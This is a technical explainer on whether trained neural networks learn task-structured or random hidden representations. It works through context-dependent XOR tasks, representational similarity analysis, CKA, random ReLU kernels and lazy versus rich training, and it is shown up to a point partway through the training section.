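# Do trained neural networks learn task-structured or random high-dimensional representations, and how is the geometry measured?

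## The question and the task used to test it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the correct answers on a set of examples. One or more hidden layers of units lie between the input and the output. The examples specify the output but not how the hidden units should respond, and many different patterns of hidden activity can lead to the same answers.

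Representational geometry describes which inputs evoke similar activity in a network and along how many independent directions that activity varies. A central question is whether training reshapes a hidden layer to fit the task, or whether the layer stays close to its initial random mixture of inputs while learning happens mainly in the output connections. Neuroscientists ask the same question about the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps animals follow rules. Single neurons there often respond to several things at once in ways that look disordered.

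A network's outputs alone cannot settle the question. For linear networks with two layers of weights, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that different hidden-layer representations can produce the same function, and that the same representation can support different functions. It calls a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine the similarities among its activity patterns, and task-agnostic if those similarities depend on the network's particular input weights. Networks can also fall between the extremes. In *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* (2026), Clark, Bordelon and colleagues varied a single parameter and obtained networks that reproduced a monkey's muscle activity about equally well, with internal connections that ranged from random to substantially restructured.

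### From inputs to points in a space

In a feedforward network, signals run from input to output without loops. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

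h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant)

A linear readout then takes a weighted sum of the hidden activities, and for a two-way decision only the sign of that sum matters. The main simulations in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) use a small network with 25 inputs for the pixels of an image, two for a context cue, 100 hidden ReLUs and one linear output.

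Each input to that network produces 100 hidden activities, which are the coordinates of a point in a 100-dimensional activity space. A linear readout divides this space in two with a flat boundary and gives a different output on each side, so the arrangement of the points determines which two-way classifications it can make.

Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *Mixed selectivity*. Two stimuli (S = 0 or 1) appear in two contexts (C = 0 or 1), and three neurons respond. If their activities are S, C and 1 − S, the four conditions form a flat rectangle, and no plane can separate one diagonal pair of corners from the other, as the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem requires. If the third neuron's activity is instead 1 − S·C, so that it is silent only when S and C are both 1, the four points form the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate them into any two groups.

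### Two accounts of the hidden layer

On the random account, each hidden unit responds to its own arbitrary mixture of the inputs. The idea goes back to Frank Rosenblatt's original perceptron, an early learning network whose intermediate layer had random connections to the inputs, as Tye and colleagues point out. Random mixing makes a network flexible because the number of classifications a linear readout can perform grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the activity patterns span. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) treats this result as central to this line of work. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign eight input conditions to two classes, and a linear readout from a large enough random ReLU layer can produce any of them. To learn a new task, the network only has to find new readout weights.

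A layer that kept every combination of input variables fully separable would need about as many units as combinations, because its activity cannot span more dimensions than it has units. Twenty binary variables already have more than a million combinations. Random mixing can also push similar inputs apart, and then a readout trained on some of them transfers poorly to the rest.

On the structured account, training fits the hidden layer to the task. Units come to respond in correlated ways, and information the task does not need shrinks or disappears. Redundancy among the units averages out noise, and the irrelevant feature interferes less with the answer. But if a later task needs information the layer has discarded, a new readout cannot recover it, and the hidden weights have to change again.

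In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) constructed artificial populations with each kind of code before analysing recordings from monkeys. The task was an XOR rule on colour and shape. In the random population, every unit's sensitivities to colour, shape and their XOR combination were drawn from one spherical Gaussian distribution. In the "minimal" population, units responded strongly to the XOR combination alone. Linear decoders recovered all three variables from the random population, but only the XOR combination from the minimal one. When decoders had to transfer between stimuli, for example from blue ones to green ones, accuracy fell to chance for the random population, while XOR decoding transferred perfectly for the minimal one. The minimal population also needed fewer units for a stable readout and tolerated more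 noise.

The noise advantage of structured codes depends on what they are compared with, though. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, argue that units responding to conjunctions of features can make transmission reliable even when individual neurons are unreliable. So mixing alone does not make a code fragile. The case for structured codes rests on the narrower point that variation in task-irrelevant directions can only interfere with the current task.

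### A task that no linear readout can solve

Testing the two accounts requires a task that clearly defines which information is irrelevant, such as a context-dependent task. In a binary version, an input has two features, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, and a cue signals context A or context B. The correct answer is a in context A and b in context B, so each feature is irrelevant half the time. Flesch and colleagues used a graded version, in which a blurred blob could take five horizontal and five vertical positions and the context determined which coordinate the network had to report.

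Suppose a linear readout tried to solve the task straight from a, b and the cue. Its score would be pa + qb + r in context A and pa + qb + s in context B, where p and q are the weights on the features, and r and s combine the weight on the cue with any constant. A positive score means +1 and a negative score means −1. The trouble comes from the four cases in which the features disagree:

| Context | (a, b) | Correct answer | Requirement |
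|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+1, −1) | +1 | p − q + r > 0 |
| B | (−1, +1) | +1 | −p + q + s > 0 |
| A | (−1, +1) | −1 | −p + q + r < 0 |
| B | (+1, −1) | −1 | p − q + s < 0 |

Adding the two requirements for the answer +1 gives r + s > 0. Adding the two for −1 gives r + s < 0. Subtract one from the other and the result is 0 > 0, so no choice of weights works. (If the readout has no constant and the cue is simply +1 or −1, then r + s = 0 and the two requirements for +1 already produce the contradiction.)

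These four cases form an XOR problem between stimulus and context. *Inter-synaptic learning of combination rules in a cortical network model* treats XOR-like combinations as the feature that many contextual rules share, because neither the context nor the stimulus alone predicts the response.

This kind of failure can be hard to spot from accuracy. For example, the score 2a + b, with 2 added in context B, gets seven of the eight cases right and misses only (+1, −1) in B.

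What is missing becomes plain when the rule is a formula. Let c be +1 in context A and −1 in context B. Then

answer = ½(a + b) + ½c(a − b)

The terms ca and cb are interactions between context and feature. No weighted sum of a, b and c contains them, so the hidden layer has to supply them, which it can do in either of the two ways.

Take the random way first. Ostojic and Fusi locate the solution in the match between a unit's input weights and its readout weight. Consider the hidden units that the cue happens to switch on in context A and off in context B. Unit i has a random weight uᵢ on a and an unrelated random weight wᵢ on b. Give it the readout weight uᵢ. An active ReLU passes its sum straight through, so the features contribute

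a·Σuᵢ² + b·Σuᵢwᵢ

to the output. Every term in Σuᵢ² is positive and the total grows in proportion to the number of units. The terms in Σuᵢwᵢ have random signs and largely cancel, as does the contribution of the cue itself. With enough units the output follows a. Units that switch on in context B can do the same for b. All of these units still respond to both features; only the readout has learned anything.

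A structured layer can manage with four units. Let A and B stand for cue inputs that equal 1 in their own context and 0 in the other:

max(0, a − B), max(0, −a − B), max(0, b − A), max(0, −b − A)

The cue holds both b units at zero in context A and both a units at zero in context B. Readout weights of +1, −1, +1 and −1 then give the correct answer every time. Flesch and colleagues wired a recurrent model (one whose units also feed back on themselves) in the same way, with motion and colour as the two features. With this wiring, the eight inputs produce only four distinct patterns in the hidden layer, because the irrelevant feature does not affect the hidden units.

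### Grid, orthogonal and parallel geometries

To compare hidden layers, Flesch and colleagues wrote down idealised arrangements of the activity patterns as coordinates and computed the distances between the patterns. They could then compare these distances with those in a trained network. The three arrangements below are for the eight cases of the running task, and the first coordinate marks the context.

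| Geometry | Context A | Context B | Distinct points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | (0, a, b) | (1, a, b) | 8 |
| Orthogonal | (0, a, 0) | (1, 0, b) | 4 |
| Parallel | (0, a, 0) | (1, b, 0) | 4 |

The grid geometry keeps both features in both contexts, forming two copies of the same square, one above the other. The orthogonal geometry keeps only the feature relevant in each context, with a and b on perpendicular axes. The parallel geometry also keeps only the relevant feature but puts it on the same axis in both contexts, so this axis represents the answer rather than a particular feature.

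The name "orthogonal" can be a little misleading, because the grid's feature axes are perpendicular too. The orthogonal geometry differs from the grid in compressing the irrelevant feature, and from the parallel geometry in the angle between the two relevant axes. In the four-unit network above, the relevant axis is (1, −1, 0, 0) in context A and (0, 0, 1, −1) in context B. Their dot product is zero and the compression is complete, so the geometry is orthogonal. It doesn't matter that the space has four axes instead of three, because rotating a whole arrangement of points doesn't change its distances or angles.

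Compression can also be partial. Let ε be the fraction of the irrelevant feature that survives, so that the patterns are (0, a, εb) in context A and (1, εa, b) in context B. The four patterns in each context then form a rectangle with sides of length 2 and 2ε. At ε = 1 both rectangles are squares and the geometry is the grid. As ε falls the rectangles narrow, and at ε = 0 each is a line. In these coordinates, the rectangles lie in parallel planes, one per context, and the long sides of one are perpendicular to the long sides of the other. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, instead describe the result as two planes at right angles.

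Even slight compression makes the task linearly solvable. The sum of the second and third coordinates is a + εb in context A and εa + b in context B, and its sign gives the correct answer for any ε below 1. When the features disagree, the sum is 1 − ε away from zero, so a disturbance of just over 0.1 can flip the answer when ε = 0.9, but it takes more than 1 when ε = 0. This is the simplest form of the structured account's claim that compressing the irrelevant feature protects the answer from noise.

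At ε = 1 the distance is zero because the grid's three coordinates are the inputs themselves, so the impossibility proof applies to them. A network that solves the task with a grid-like hidden layer must therefore represent more than the grid. Random projections roughly preserve the distances between inputs, which makes the grid the most visible structure, while the interactions that the readout relies on are in additional, less visible dimensions.

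### Why mixed selectivity does not decide the matter

Finding single units with nonlinear mixed selectivity is not evidence that a network's representation is random. Tye and colleagues distinguish pure selectivity, where a unit follows one variable, from linear mixed selectivity, where its activity is a weighted sum of several variables, and nonlinear mixed selectivity, where its activity cannot be written as a weighted sum. Random hidden layers contain many nonlinear mixed units, but all the units in the four-unit network are also of this kind: max(0, a − B) is active only when a = +1 and the context is A, and the other three are just as selective for a conjunction. The task cannot be solved without interactions between variables, so any network that solves it from separate inputs for a, b and context must contain some nonlinear mixed units.

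Random and structured mixed selectivity differ in how the mixtures are distributed across the population. Ostojic and Fusi represent each unit as a point whose coordinates are its sensitivities to the task variables. The points form a single round cloud when the selectivity is random, and a stretched cloud or separate clusters when it is structured. For example, one cluster might contain units sensitive to a in context A, and another units sensitive to b in context B.

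Whether a unit is labeled purely or mixed selective also depends on which variables the experimenter chooses. A unit that encodes the correct answer in both contexts is nonlinearly mixed with respect to a, b and context, but purely selective with respect to the answer. The kind of selectivity also doesn't determine the number of dimensions. Wójcik and colleagues observe that a highly structured population with pure selectivity for many variables can span more dimensions than a randomly mixed population that responds to only a few.

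## How dissimilarity matrices describe a hidden layer

The units of two separately trained networks do not correspond to one another, or to the neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, so researchers cannot compare two hidden layers unit by unit. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed comparing brain recordings and computational models by measuring the distances between activity patterns within each system, then comparing those distances across systems. The distances go into a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table with one row and one column per condition. The procedure is known by the paper's title, or RSA for short.

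*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the dissimilarity matrix as a summary of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. The matrix therefore suits context-dependent tasks, where the open question is how strongly the representation still distinguishes stimuli by the irrelevant feature.

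### From activity patterns to a table of distances

The analyst first chooses the conditions. The running example has eight, one for each combination of a, b and context. Flesch and colleagues used 50, with 25 blob positions in each of two contexts. The set must include pairs that differ only in the irrelevant feature, because the distance between the two conditions in such a pair measures compression most directly.

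This first choice can matter more than any later one. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) tested how well 27 representations of speech recover the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Pre-trained models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545 on the study's similarity score. Swapping some vowel categories for others, while keeping the number fixed, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, whereas going from five categories to twenty-eight changed it by only 0.005.

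Next, researchers present each input to the artificial network once and record the activity of every hidden unit after the nonlinearity. Brain responses to the same input vary from trial to trial, so experimenters average them over repeated presentations.

Then the analyst computes a distance for every pair of patterns. With n conditions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for the running example and 1,225 for the 50 conditions of Flesch and colleagues. The usual choice for networks is the Euclidean distance, whose square is

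d²(i, j) = Σₖ (hᵢₖ − hⱼₖ)²

where hᵢₖ is the activity of unit k in condition i. Dividing by the number of units makes layers of different widths comparable. The Euclidean distance also has a direct link to decoding. If noise has the same strength in every direction, the distance between two patterns determines how well a linear readout can tell them apart.

The correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two patterns across units. It does not depend on a pattern's average activity or overall strength, so it can hide graded information. In the four-unit network from the previous section, a = 1 and a = 2 in context A give the patterns (1, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 0). Their Euclidean distance is 1, but their correlation distance is 0.

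Squared Euclidean distances and inner products carry nearly the same information. If Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of patterns i and j, then

d²(i, j) = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ

and this is how Flesch and colleagues computed hidden-layer RDMs when they added a penalty to training that pushed the layer toward a chosen geometry. One can also go backwards, from distances to inner products, after moving the origin to the average pattern. The RDM therefore fixes the whole arrangement of points except for its position, its rotation and any mirror reflection. It contains no trace of which unit did what.

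### Why noisy data need cross-validated distances

Noise makes measured distances too large. Suppose two conditions evoke exactly the same true pattern. Two noisy measurements of it will still differ, and a squared difference cannot be negative, so the estimate comes out above zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, worked out the size of the bias. If the data consist of M independent parts, such as separate scanner runs, and the analyst averages the patterns before squaring, the expected result is

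true squared distance + (noise variance of the difference) / M

Noise can make complete compression of an irrelevant feature look partial. If the true squared distances are 0 for the irrelevant feature and 4 for the relevant one, and noise adds 1 to both, the measured values are 1 and 5.

Cross-validation removes the bias. The analyst measures the difference between two patterns in separate parts of the data, multiplies the measurements from different parts, and averages over all such combinations, rather than multiplying one noisy measurement by itself. The noise in separate parts is independent, so its product averages out to zero. If the distances are also corrected for the noise in each channel, neuroscientists call the result the crossnobis distance. When the true distance is zero, the estimates scatter around zero, so some are negative. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis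 in Brains and Beyond* (2024) points out that the measure is therefore no longer a distance in the mathematical sense.

However, this makes the estimate noisier. When the true distance is zero, the variance grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the number of parts, so it doubles with two parts and rises by a fifth with six.

The bias is often harmless, because adding the same amount to every entry of the RDM does not change its correlation with a model RDM. An uneven bias, however, can make one model fit better than another even when there is no signal. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions that contained only noise, with a correlation of 0.15 between the noise in neighbouring conditions. They compared a model that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 against one that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The first model fitted better about 77% of the time with ordinary distances,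 but only half the time with cross-validated distances.

For their brain scans, Flesch and colleagues used correlation distances only between patterns from different runs. Noise still weakens these correlations, but if it weakens them all by the same factor, it changes only the scale and offset of the RDM, both of which their later analysis standardised. These steps are unnecessary for an artificial network without internal noise, because it gives the same hidden activity each time it receives the same input.

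### Model matrices for the running task

A model RDM is the table of distances that a hypothesis predicts. Flesch and colleagues derived all three of theirs from the coordinates of the grid. Let X_A be a matrix with one row (0, a, b) for each stimulus in context A, and X_B the matching matrix with rows (1, a, b) for context B. Let P_A be the projection that sets the third coordinate to zero, P_B the one that sets the second coordinate to zero, and R a 90-degree rotation in the plane of the two features. Stacking one block on top of the other gives the three models:

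Grid: X_A over X_B

Orthogonal: X_A·P_A over X_B·P_B

Parallel: X_A·P_A·R over X_B·P_B

The rotation R turns the relevant axis of context A onto the relevant axis of context B, in the direction that aligns stimuli with the same correct answer. The squared distances for the eight conditions are as follows.

| Pair of conditions | Pairs | Grid | Orthogonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same context, only the relevant feature differs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
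| Same context, only the irrelevant feature differs | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same context, both features differ | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Different contexts | 16 | 1, 5 or 9 | 3 | 1 or 5 |

The orthogonal and parallel models predict the same distances within a context and differ only in the distances between contexts. In the orthogonal model, every between-context distance is 3, because a point on one axis is equally far from both ends of a perpendicular axis with the same centre. In the parallel model, the distance is 1 if the two conditions have the same correct answer and 5 if they do not. In the grid model, it is 1, 5 or 9, depending on whether zero, one or two features differ.

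### Comparing a measured matrix with the models

Both matrices are symmetric, so the analyst lists the entries from one triangle of each and compares the lists. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a family of methods because the analyst chooses two functions, one to compare patterns within a system and another to compare the resulting matrices.

The second function should fit what the model predicts. A Spearman rank correlation is enough if the model predicts only the order of the distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend a different rank measure, Kendall's τ_A, if any model predicts ties, and the orthogonal model predicts a sixteen-way tie. A Pearson correlation also takes the relative spacing of the distances into account. With cross-validated distances, zero is meaningful, and the cosine between the two lists of distances can use this information because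 it does not subtract their means.

Correlating one model at a time has a drawback: the models resemble each other. Across the 28 squared distances above, the orthogonal and parallel models correlate at 0.64, so a layer that matches one will partly match the other. (The grid correlates at 0.24 with the orthogonal model and 0.15 with the parallel one.) Flesch and colleagues therefore entered all three into one multiple regression:

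RDM_hidden = β₀ + β₁·RDM_grid + β₂·RDM_orthogonal + β₃·RDM_parallel

after standardising each list to mean zero and unit variance. Each coefficient then reflects what a model explains beyond the other two. For the human brain data, where the stimuli were pictures of trees with varying densities of leaves and branches, they added four competitors. One was a rotated grid, two contained a single feature regardless of context, and one placed all the trees along a diagonal, as if people ignored the context and judged both features together.

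The four-unit network is a useful check on such comparisons. Its geometry is orthogonal, but its correlation with the orthogonal model is 0.94 rather than 1. Its four distinct patterns, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, are all equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2, while the model predicts a ratio of 4 to 3 between distances within and between contexts. This mismatch comes from the spacing between contexts, not from compression or angle. The model places the contexts one unit apart, but they would be √2 apart in this network, rescaled to match.

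### Fitting continuous parameters

That mismatch is one reason to let the model vary. Flesch and colleagues built a second kind of model RDM with six adjustable parameters. Four control how much each context shrinks its relevant and its irrelevant feature, one rotates the features of context A relative to those of context B, and one sets the separation between contexts. In the notation of the running example, the coordinates are

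Context A: (0, (1 − r_A)a, (1 − i_A)b), then rotated by θ

Context B: (δ, (1 − i_B)a, (1 − r_B)b)

The parameters r and i are the compression of the relevant and irrelevant features, and δ is the context offset. All three models have δ = 1 and r = 0. The grid model has i = 0 and θ = 0°, the orthogonal model has i = 1 and θ = 0°, and the parallel model has i = 1 and θ = 90°.

Everything in between is now available too. With complete compression of the irrelevant feature, for example, the squared distance between a condition in context A with relevant value a and one in context B with relevant value b′ is

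δ² + 2 − 2ab′·sin θ

At 0° this is 3 for every pair. At 90° it is 1 or 5, and at 45° it is about 1.6 or 4.4.

Labeling a network by whichever fixed model fits better can hide how much it has compressed the irrelevant feature. Let ε again be the fraction of that feature that survives, so that ε = 1 − i in both contexts. At ε = 0.5, the network has halved the irrelevant feature and cut that feature's contribution to squared distances to a quarter, yet the network's squared distances still correlate better with the grid (0.84) than with the orthogonal model (0.70). The better-fitting model changes at about ε = 0.42, where both correlations are close to 0.78. Networks just above and just below that value would get different labels despite having almost the same geometry, while networks with ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 would get the same label.

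The regression coefficients do not measure compression either. The weight on the grid RDM is not the amount of the irrelevant feature that survives, because a partly compressed layer is not a weighted mixture of the grid and orthogonal RDMs. Shrinking the irrelevant feature to ε multiplies its squared distances within a context by ε², but it multiplies the spread of the distances between contexts by ε. At ε = 0.5, the distances within a context would require a grid weight of 0.25 and the spread between contexts would require 0.5, so no single weight fits both. The parameterised model fits all 28 distances exactly with one value of ε.

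The extra freedom makes the parameters harder to fit. Flesch and colleagues fitted them by least squares and found that the result depended on the starting values, so they averaged over 1,000 random starts. That average is meaningful only if most runs end up near the same solution.

A model with more parameters can also fit noise. To guard against this, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, fit a flexible model to some conditions and subjects and score it on others. Splitting the conditions leaves few of the RDM's distances for scoring, because each fold includes only the distances between its own conditions. By their rules of thumb, eight conditions allow two folds, each with four conditions and six distances to score. Fifty conditions allow five folds with 45 distances each.

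The parameterised model still covers only flat arrangements in three dimensions, so it cannot fully describe a layer that also contains interaction terms such as context × a, even if the six parameters fit well.

### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning researchers more often compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. Let X and Y hold the activities of two layers for the same inputs, one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

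CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared inner products between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. The same number results from building the matrix of inner products between inputs for each layer, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. CKA is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no unit in one correlates with any unit in the other.

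RSA and CKA are thus closely related. Both compare tables of relations among inputs, and *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats them as two ways of comparing XXᵀ with YYᵀ. They differ in that CKA uses centred inner products where RSA usually uses distances, fixes the comparison function where RSA lets the analyst choose it, and includes the diagonal of the matrix. The three model geometries show how much these differences can change the score.

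| Pair of models | Correlation of squared distances | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and orthogonal | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Grid and parallel | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Orthogonal and parallel | 0.64 | 0.73 |

In this example, the diagonal accounts for the entire gap. All eight patterns are equally far from the mean pattern in each model, so distances and inner products contain the same information, and CKA equals the correlation between the inner products with the diagonal included. A score of 0.5 therefore means something different on each scale. Distances that share a condition also share its noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved more generally that correcting the RDM cosine for these dependencies, while using ordinary, biased distances, gives exactly linear CKA.

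Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to stretching, even though the next layer could undo the stretching with its own weights. An older method, canonical correlation analysis, gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of a layer. They proved that such a measure cannot distinguish between any two layers whose patterns span as many dimensions as there are inputs, which can easily happen with eight conditions and 100 hidden units.

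Compression is also a form of stretching. Suppose a layer shrinks feature b to a tenth of its size in both contexts and leaves the rest of the grid unchanged. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two layers weakly aligned when a linear map plus a constant shift turns one into the other. By that standard, the original and compressed layers match perfectly, but their linear CKA is 0.72.

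Kernel versions of CKA replace the inner product with another similarity function. A common choice, a narrow Gaussian function of distance, gives more weight to close neighbours, though Kornblith and colleagues found that it made little difference in most of their experiments. A bigger concern is that the standard estimator inflates scores when there are few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains this bias and describes a corrected version that is close to zero when two layers agree no more than chance would predict.

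The choice between RSA and CKA may change the emphasis of a result more than its conclusions. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) used three measures to make the same comparison of brain responses to scenes. Across brain areas, agreement was 0.99 between RSA using Pearson correlations and RSA using rank correlations, and 0.91 between Pearson RSA and CKA. CKA gave relatively higher scores to one region of higher visual cortex and lower scores to early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions.

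### Why a random layer keeps the similarity structure of its input

A layer of random weights can produce an RDM that nearly matches the grid without any learning, so a match does not by itself show that a network has learned to represent both features. We can calculate the random layer's RDM for the running example.

If the network has four inputs (a, b, and two cue inputs, one set to 1 and the other to 0), every input vector has a squared length of 3. Switching the context changes both cue inputs by 1, which adds 2 to the squared distance, and flipping a feature adds 4. The squared distance between two different input vectors can therefore be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The angle θ between two vectors a distance d apart satisfies cos θ = 1 − d²/6.

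Now pass these inputs through a very large number of ReLU units whose weights come from a standard normal distribution. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, give a formula for the inner products in such a layer, known as the arc-cosine kernel. Adjusted to an average per unit, the inner product of two patterns is (3/2π)·J(θ), with

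J(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ

J(0) equals π, so the inner product of a pattern with itself is 3/2. Putting both into the formula for distances gives an average squared difference per unit of

3 − (3/π)·J(θ)

| What differs | Pairs | Input | Random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| One feature | 8 | 4 | 1.49 |
| Context and one feature | 8 | 6 | 2.05 |
| Both features | 4 | 8 | 2.49 |
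| Context and both features | 4 | 10 | 2.82 |

The layer compresses large distances more than small ones. The slope of J is −(π − θ) sin θ, which is negative at every angle between 0 and π, so inputs that are further apart in angle are always further apart in the hidden layer. The rank correlation between the input RDM and the hidden RDM is exactly 1, and the Pearson correlation and linear CKA are both 0.99.

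The grid model, with values of 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 for the same five kinds of pair, has the same order. Its rank correlation with the random layer is therefore also 1, even though a linear readout can solve the task from the random layer but not from the grid. This is why Flesch and colleagues interpret a good fit of the grid model as a sign that the hidden weights have barely changed.

Among other conditions, the result requires inputs of equal length, because otherwise the hidden distance depends on length as well as angle. For example, two inputs that point in the same direction with lengths 1 and 2 have a squared distance of 1, as do two perpendicular inputs that each have squared length 0.5. After the random layer, the squared distance is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.34 for the second.

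The layer must also be wide. With 100 units, the entry of 2.05 would typically differ from its average by almost 0.4, enough that neighbouring entries could swap order. With 10,000 units, the difference would be about 0.04. A random layer can also only pass on a grid that is already in the input. In the images used by Flesch and colleagues, neighbouring blobs overlapped, so images of nearby positions already had similar pixels.

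Multiplying all the random weights by the same number multiplies every distance by that number, so before training, networks with tiny and with large initial weights have the same RDM up to scale.

Adding more random layers also changes little. The patterns become more similar, but the pairs keep the same order of similarity. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) notes that one can apply the kernel repeatedly to describe deep networks. In the running example, the cosines between different inputs range from −0.67 to 0.67. They range from 0.06 to 0.73 after one random layer and from 0.35 to 0.77 after two.

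### What a three-dimensional picture can distort

Papers on representational geometry usually plot the points. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) makes such a plot from an RDM by finding points in two or three dimensions whose distances match those in the RDM as closely as possible. Classical MDS converts the squared distances into centred inner products, finds the directions along which the points vary most, and keeps the first few. Metric MDS adjusts the points step by step to minimise the squared errors in the distances. Flesch and colleagues used metric MDS for hidden layers and classical MDS to draw their best-fitting parameterised models.

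The axes of an MDS plot have no meaning, because rotating or reflecting the plot leaves all distances unchanged. A three-dimensional plot can show the distances in the grid, orthogonal and parallel models exactly, since these models were built from at most three coordinates. A two-dimensional plot of the four-unit network's four equidistant patterns would have to place some pairs closer together than others, because at most three points in a plane can be equally far apart.

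The random layer loses something more important. Its eight patterns span seven dimensions around their mean, and the distances in the table above determine how much variance each one holds:

| Dimension | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| a | 34.0% |
| b | 34.0% |
| Context | 17.1% |
| a × b | 7.1% |
| Context × a | 3.7% |
| Context × b | 3.7% |
| Context × a × b | 0.4% |

Classical MDS in three dimensions keeps a, b and context, which account for 85% of the variance. The resulting plot shows two stacked squares. It understates the squared distance between the same stimulus in different contexts by almost a third, but the squared distance between opposite corners of the figure by less than 1%.

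Among other things, the plot leaves out the two interactions between context and feature that a linear readout needs to solve the task. Together they account for about 7% of the variance. Someone looking only at the plot would wrongly conclude that no linear readout could solve the task.

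## How starting weights decide whether the hidden layer learns

Two networks with the same units, training data and training procedure can end up with different hidden layers because they started from different weights. In the running example, one network may keep its random hidden layer and train only its readout weights, while the other may reshape the layer around the relevant feature.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. Which weights change most depends on where they all start. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used "lazy training" to describe a network that behaves throughout training like a linear approximation around its starting weights. Researchers had noticed this in very wide networks, but Chizat and colleagues showed that lazy training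 depends on the scale of the network's output, and that almost any network can train this way. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) worked out how the size of the starting weights moves a network between lazy and rich learning, and how this changes the function it learns.

### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

Let w be the list of all the network's weights, w₀ their starting values and f(x; w) the output for input x. Near the start,

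f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀)

where g(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each weight. This approximation is linear in the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of x. For the squared error ½Σⱼ(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σⱼ(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)g(xⱼ). The output for any input x then changes by

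Δf(x) = −η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It measures how much correcting an error on x′ also changes the output for x. If the gradients stay the same during training, so does K, and the trained network's output is its starting output plus a weighted sum of the similarities K(x, xⱼ). Training is then regression with a fixed kernel, because it only sets the coefficients of that sum.

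For a layer of ReLUs with input weights wᵢ and readout weights vᵢ, the kernel has two parts:

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′) + (x·x′) Σᵢ vᵢ²

where the second sum includes only units that are active for both inputs. The first part comes from the readout weights and is the inner product of the two hidden patterns. For a wide random layer, this is the arc-cosine kernel from the previous section. The second part comes from the hidden weights. A lazy network is therefore not quite the same as a frozen random layer with a trained readout, because many tiny changes to hidden weights can add up to a noticeable change in the output.

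### Why a large output scale keeps weights near their start

Suppose the starting output is zero, and multiply the network's output by a large number α. Every gradient is now α times larger, so the weights only need to move about 1/α as far to change the output by a given amount. Over such a short distance the gradients themselves hardly change, and the linear approximation stays accurate while the loss falls. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α. Their rule of thumb for the squared error is that training is lazy when

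κ = (distance from starting output to target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

is much smaller than 1. The slope is the size of the gradient, and the curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

The smallest network that shows the effect has one input weight u and one output weight v:

f = uvx

The hidden activity is ux. Suppose there is one training example, with x = 1 and target 1. Both weights u and v start at s, and we subtract the starting output s² so that the network's output begins at zero. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps u² − v² constant, because each weight changes in proportion to the other. The two weights therefore stay equal and end at √(s² + 1).

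| Starting weights s | κ | Final weights | Relative change | Growth of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.005 | 905% | ×101 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 41% | ×2 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 10.050 | 0.5% | ×1.01 |

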